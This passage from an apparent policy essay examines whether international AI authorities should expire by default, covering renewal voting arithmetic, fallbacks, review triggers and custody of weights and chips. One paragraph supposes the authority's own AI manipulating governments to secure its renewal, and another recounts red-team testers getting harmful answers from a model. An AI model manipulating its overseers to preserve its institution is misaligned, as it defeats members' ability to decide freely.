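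Open-ended agreements can collapse too. MIRI argues that a ban could survive without every country taking part, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could hold back the rest. This helps address the worry that a country might refuse to join or might leave, but not the worry about expiry, which would release all the coalition's members at once.

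An end date would also give powerful members something to bargain with. If MIRI's council had to renew its agreement by consensus, the United States and China would each have a veto. In the agenda-setter model, the government less afraid of a lapse has the advantage. Here that might be the government that was more confident of winning a race or took the dangers of AI less seriously. It could ask for looser limits or something unrelated, such as an end to trade restrictions.

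Finke suggests that drafters could let a chosen group of members approve the next phase when unanimity seems too unlikely. That would stop a minor member from holding up renewal, but it would do little to reduce the leverage of the United States or China, because an agreement to limit AI would lose much of its purpose if it continued without one of them. Removing the end date would not eliminate that leverage either, because each could then refuse to relax a ban that the other considered unnecessary.

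The authority might influence the vote on its own renewal. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that large staffs may already help international organisations survive. An authority with advanced AI could have more effective ways to do so. It could predict what each government would accept, draft persuasive arguments for every delegation, or supply the systems that ministers used to get advice. MacAskill wants limits on the AI's instructions so that it is not loyal to any single country or person. Members would also need to prevent the AI from being loyal to the project itself.

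This objection applies at least as much to an authority with no end date. Suppose any change from the default requires support from members holding two-thirds of the votes. Supporters would then need two-thirds to save an authority that ends by default, but only slightly more than one-third to prevent the closure of one that continues by default. An authority trying to survive would therefore need fewer votes if it had no end date, although an approaching deadline would give it a stronger reason to seek them.

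Forethought wants members to settle the permanent rules later, partly because AGI and superintelligence could help them think. But advice from the project's own AI is also the easiest way to manipulate them. Members could compare answers from several independently built systems, but if the project had a monopoly on the most advanced AI, they would have only weaker systems to check it with.

### Building AI or restraining it

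Many of these arguments depend on what would stop when the mandate lapsed. If a body that restrains AI closes, governments and companies become free to do what it prohibited. If a body that builds AI closes, one developer stops work, which might make the world safer or hand the lead to another developer.

MacAskill's treaty would do both jobs, because members would build AGI together and also restrict training outside the project. The two parts could have different default rules:

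| | Restrictions on outside training continue | Restrictions on outside training end |
|---|---|---|
| The project continues | The project keeps its special position | The project competes with national and private developers |
| The project ends | No member may build beyond the threshold without some new authority's approval | Members may all resume development separately |

The case for an end date is stronger for an authority that builds AI itself. Such a project would gather dangerous power in one place, and its members could end it without permitting the same work elsewhere. But they would have to write the restrictions on that work to outlast the project. MacAskill's draft makes the project responsible for approving outside training, so if it closed without a successor, it would be unclear who was in charge of the permissions.

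If members of a body that only restrains AI cannot agree on whether to renew it, the better default depends on how harmful and how likely each mistake is. Suppose losing a ban they still needed would do twenty times as much harm as keeping one they no longer needed. If *p* is the chance that they still need the ban, the expected harm is 20*p* from a lapse and 1 − *p* from continuation. A lapse is the better default only if *p* is below 1/21, or about 5%.

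People will disagree about the figure of twenty. Someone who thinks advanced AI would soon cure many diseases might judge wrongly losing a ban to be only twice as harmful as wrongly keeping it. A lapse would then be better whenever *p* was below a third. People who fear human extinction would choose a number far higher than twenty. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the authority would abuse its powers, which would make keeping it more harmful.

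National laws might reduce the effects of a lapse. MIRI's agreement would require each government to penalise prohibited research, and those laws would remain until its legislature repealed them, much as countries' laws against money laundering would have remained if the Financial Action Task Force's mandate had expired. But international inspections would stop, so a government that kept its own companies under control could still fear that a rival was not doing the same.

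### Who could renew MacAskill's project?

MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the project's equity and the eight other founders a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", including those that stay outside the project but respect its limits. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though companies would not get votes. Ordinary decisions would need a majority of the votes, and major ones, including treaty amendments, two-thirds.

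The published note contains two versions of the rule for major decisions. In the main text, a decision also needs agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement. Renewal is not on the list of major decisions, so drafters would also have to decide whether it counts as one.

The following example makes five assumptions:

- The project lapses on a set date unless members renew it, which MacAskill does not propose.
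- Countries hold all the equity, and every 1% carries one vote, for a total of 100.
- The eight smaller founders have equal shares, or 1.875 votes each.
- A motion needs the stated fraction of all 100 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.
- Two-thirds of the founders means six of the nine, and the United States counts as one.

| Rule for renewal | Who can renew the project | Who can block renewal |
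|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Two-thirds of votes | The United States with at least 14⅔ votes from others | The United States alone, or others with more than 33⅓ votes |
| Two-thirds of votes and of founders | The United States with five other founders and at least 14⅔ votes from others in total | The United States alone, any four founders, or others with more than 33⅓ votes |
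| Two-thirds of founders only | Any six founders | Any four founders |

If renewal required a simple majority, the United States could renew the project by 52 votes to 48 even if every other member voted against it. If renewal required two-thirds of the votes, the nine founders could renew the project by themselves, with 67 votes against the 66⅔ needed. The United States could also do so without the other eight founders if it had the support of whoever bought the 23%, because together they would have 75 votes.

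If the founders' test were added, Canada, New Zealand, Australia and the Netherlands could block renewal with 7.5 votes between them. To secure renewal, the United States would need the support of at least five other founders and a few votes from elsewhere. A test that counted only founders would let six of the smaller ones renew the project over American objections, which is presumably why MacAskill does not suggest it.

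Now suppose the project continues unless members vote to end it, and the same thresholds apply to that vote. The groups that could block renewal can now block closure instead:

| Rule | Who can close the project if it lapses by default | Who can close it if it continues by default |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Two-thirds of votes | The United States alone, or others with more than 33⅓ votes | The United States with at least 14⅔ votes from others |
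| Two-thirds of votes and of founders | The United States alone, any four founders, or others with more than 33⅓ votes | The United States with five other founders and at least 14⅔ votes from others in total |
| Two-thirds of founders only | Any four founders | Any six founders |

Under a simple majority, it hardly matters whether the project lapses or continues by default, because the United States can get its way as long as it votes. The default matters most under the version in MacAskill's main text. Four worried allies could end the project if it lapsed by default, but if it continued by default, all eight allies and every other shareholder together could not end it without the United States.

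The allies' legal power may give them less leverage than it appears to in the table. The United States would have half the project's data centres on its territory, and probably the companies that built the models. If the project lapsed, the United States could continue with a national one, while New Zealand could not. The allies would therefore find it hard to make a convincing threat not to renew unless they could also stop the machines. For this reason, MacAskill wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches.

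The results also change if companies buy much of the 23%. If they bought all of it and the members didn't count these non-voting shares in the total, only 77 votes would remain. The United States would have 52, or 67.5%, and could pass a two-thirds vote alone. The same could happen early on, before other countries had bought their shares. If the total instead stayed at 100, companies' shares would work like permanent abstentions, and six of the smaller founders could block a two-thirds vote with their combined 11.25 votes. Drafters would have to decide which total to use, and only the separate test for founders would protect the smaller founders under both.

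### End dates for single powers

Members could keep the authority and let some of its powers expire. Under MIRI's agreement, for example, the head of the technical body could change key thresholds in an emergency, but the change would last at most thirty days unless the council approved it (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). The official could act faster than two rival governments could negotiate, without gaining a lasting right to make the rules.

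Cancelling an emergency change is riskier if the change tightened the rules than if it loosened them. Suppose the official lowers the limit after researchers discover a much more efficient way to train AI. If China or the United States refuses its approval, the old limit returns after thirty days and the dangerous training becomes legal again. Drafters could therefore let emergency restrictions last longer than emergency permissions, and require both council members to agree before lifting a restriction early.

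The power to attack data centres may be the best candidate for a separate end date. MIRI's proposed agreement would authorise it indefinitely, although each attack would have to stop once the threat was gone. If this power needed regular renewal while inspections and chip controls did not, a dispute over the use of force could not end the whole agreement. But a country planning to cheat might wait for the power to lapse.

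### A safe fallback

Alternatively, a more limited mandate could take effect when the full one expires. An AGI project could stop training new models but keep guarding the existing ones. A body that restrains AI could keep its current limits and inspectors but lose the power to add new restrictions. Finke's two-year extension would do something similar, but only if members agreed to it.

A safe fallback would make a lapse less frightening, so a member could demand less in exchange for its vote. The fallback would still favour some members over others. If training stopped by default, a government that wanted a long pause could refuse every plan to restart. A country with a large lead might be content with a freeze, while one that was behind might fear being stuck there. The founders would have to bargain over the fallback before they knew who would benefit from it, which could make agreement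 easier.

The freeze could also become permanent. Members who had meant to freeze AI for a year might remain deadlocked for twenty, and people would go without whatever benefits safe AI could have brought. Setting a later date to reconsider the freeze would help only if the members had a new way to decide, such as a lower voting threshold, because otherwise they would have the same argument again.

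### Independent review before the vote

Before voting on renewal, members will need evidence that does not come only from the authority. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests checks for a project run by the United States government. The developers would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe, a separate team would estimate the risks, and a board of technical experts could refuse permission to continue. An international authority could use the same arrangement before a renewal vote, with reviewers chosen by several governments.

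Finke explains why a panel of experts might still fail to settle the matter. One government may care most about AI that escapes human control and another about unemployment, and either may be more or less cautious than the panel. Governments might also see a binding verdict as a loss of sovereignty and refuse to join. It would be easier to ask the panel narrower questions, such as whether a system can resist attempts to make it produce dangerous instructions.

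Narrow tests can mislead, though. Finke describes a trial in which testers together spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from one AI system. They often succeeded, but no tester did so on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Reviewers who had relied on the first result would have given members too much confidence just before the renewal vote.

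A useful review would report what the testers could not examine, and would finish early enough for members to order more work. The reviewers should also have their own access to the models and chips, because otherwise the authority would control most of the evidence about itself. UN peacekeeping already has this problem, even though its subjects are far less complicated.

### Timing the vote by progress in AI

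A five-year mandate could be much too long if AI improves quickly and needlessly short if it stalls. Forethought describes a proposal for a convention that would begin when AI crossed defined thresholds of ability. The United States would pause its most advanced AI development for one month and call other countries together to draft treaties. This would tie the convention's timing to AI's progress, but a month is very little time to negotiate treaties.

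Hastings-Woodhouse combines three triggers for safety reports: a regular interval (such as every three months), a set increase in "effective compute", and the appearance of specified dangerous abilities. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as additional computing power. The report notes that AI companies had set their own testing triggers at different levels, from a doubling at OpenAI to a sixfold increase at Google DeepMind.

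If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a trigger set at each fourfold increase would occur about every seven months. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, it would occur every two years. Members could hardly renegotiate a treaty every seven months, so frequent triggers are better used for safety reports or permission to train the next model than for votes on whether the authority should continue.

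Members would also argue about whether AI had crossed a threshold. A project that had to renegotiate its powers within five years of AGI might not want to announce that it had built AGI. MacAskill's expert committee could help, if the project did not choose the experts. The fixed limit of 2045 is a sensible safeguard because members would have to act by then even if they never agreed on what counted as AGI.

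If an AI authority's mandate came up for review only after a large advance in AI, it might continue indefinitely without review, because the authority's own restrictions could slow progress. The mandate would therefore also need a maximum interval between reviews. Members could also use harmful incidents as a trigger, but Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions might cause an incident on purpose.

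### Weights, chips and secrets

If an AI authority's mandate expired, it would leave behind things that were still dangerous, whereas a peacekeeping mission can send its soldiers home. Members would have to decide in advance who would receive those things.

The most valuable asset would be the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough computers can use to run it. Under MacAskill's proposal, the project would own its models, so drafters would need to name a new owner or require the models' destruction if the project ended. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among its nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

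Forethought mentions one method, Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the secret key as a point on a curve and gives each founder another point. With a threshold of six, the curve is a polynomial of degree five, so any six points determine it and reveal the key, while five reveal nothing about the key. If four of the nine founders destroyed their shares after the mandate lapsed, the remaining five could never recover the key. Everyone would have to know before the vote whether founders were required or forbidden to destroy their shares.

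Encrypting a model's weights protects only the stored copy. To run the model, the project has to decrypt them inside a data centre, and somebody there might copy them. Inspectors would therefore need to check for copies before the mandate ended, while they still had the right to enter.

The same question of custody applies to chips. Under MIRI's rules, a country that withdraws gives control of its chips to the governments that remain, but if the whole agreement expires, none remain. Members could appoint a third country or a separate agency to hold the chips, or keep the inspectors at work until the owners had disabled the chips. In a variation that Forethought credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder would own some of the AGI project's chips and could destroy its own at any time. After a lapse, each founder would presumably keep its chips, and the United States could have the largest share.

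Scher and colleagues also mention hardware locks that would stop a chip from working unless several governments kept approving it. If the approvals stopped when the agreement lapsed, the chips would stop too. This would make a race much harder to start, but it could also shut down AI systems in hospitals and businesses, which the agreement was supposed to leave alone. Locks that blocked only new training would be better if engineers could make them reliable.

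The authority's files would be harder to take back. Under MIRI's agreement, developers seeking approval for a large training run would hand over their code and give inspectors supervised access to their data. The technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If the authority expired, each country would still know where the other's chips were and how its models worked, which could help it copy the models or choose targets for an attack.

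Members could agree to delete these records, but nobody could verify that an intelligence service had done so. It would be safer to collect less from the start and let inspectors examine sensitive material only on site. The duties to keep secrets and protect whistleblowers should also continue after the agreement ends, as an investor's rights do under a survival clause. Otherwise, an engineer who knew about a hidden data centre might stay silent as the end date approached, because the government they reported might soon be free to retaliate.
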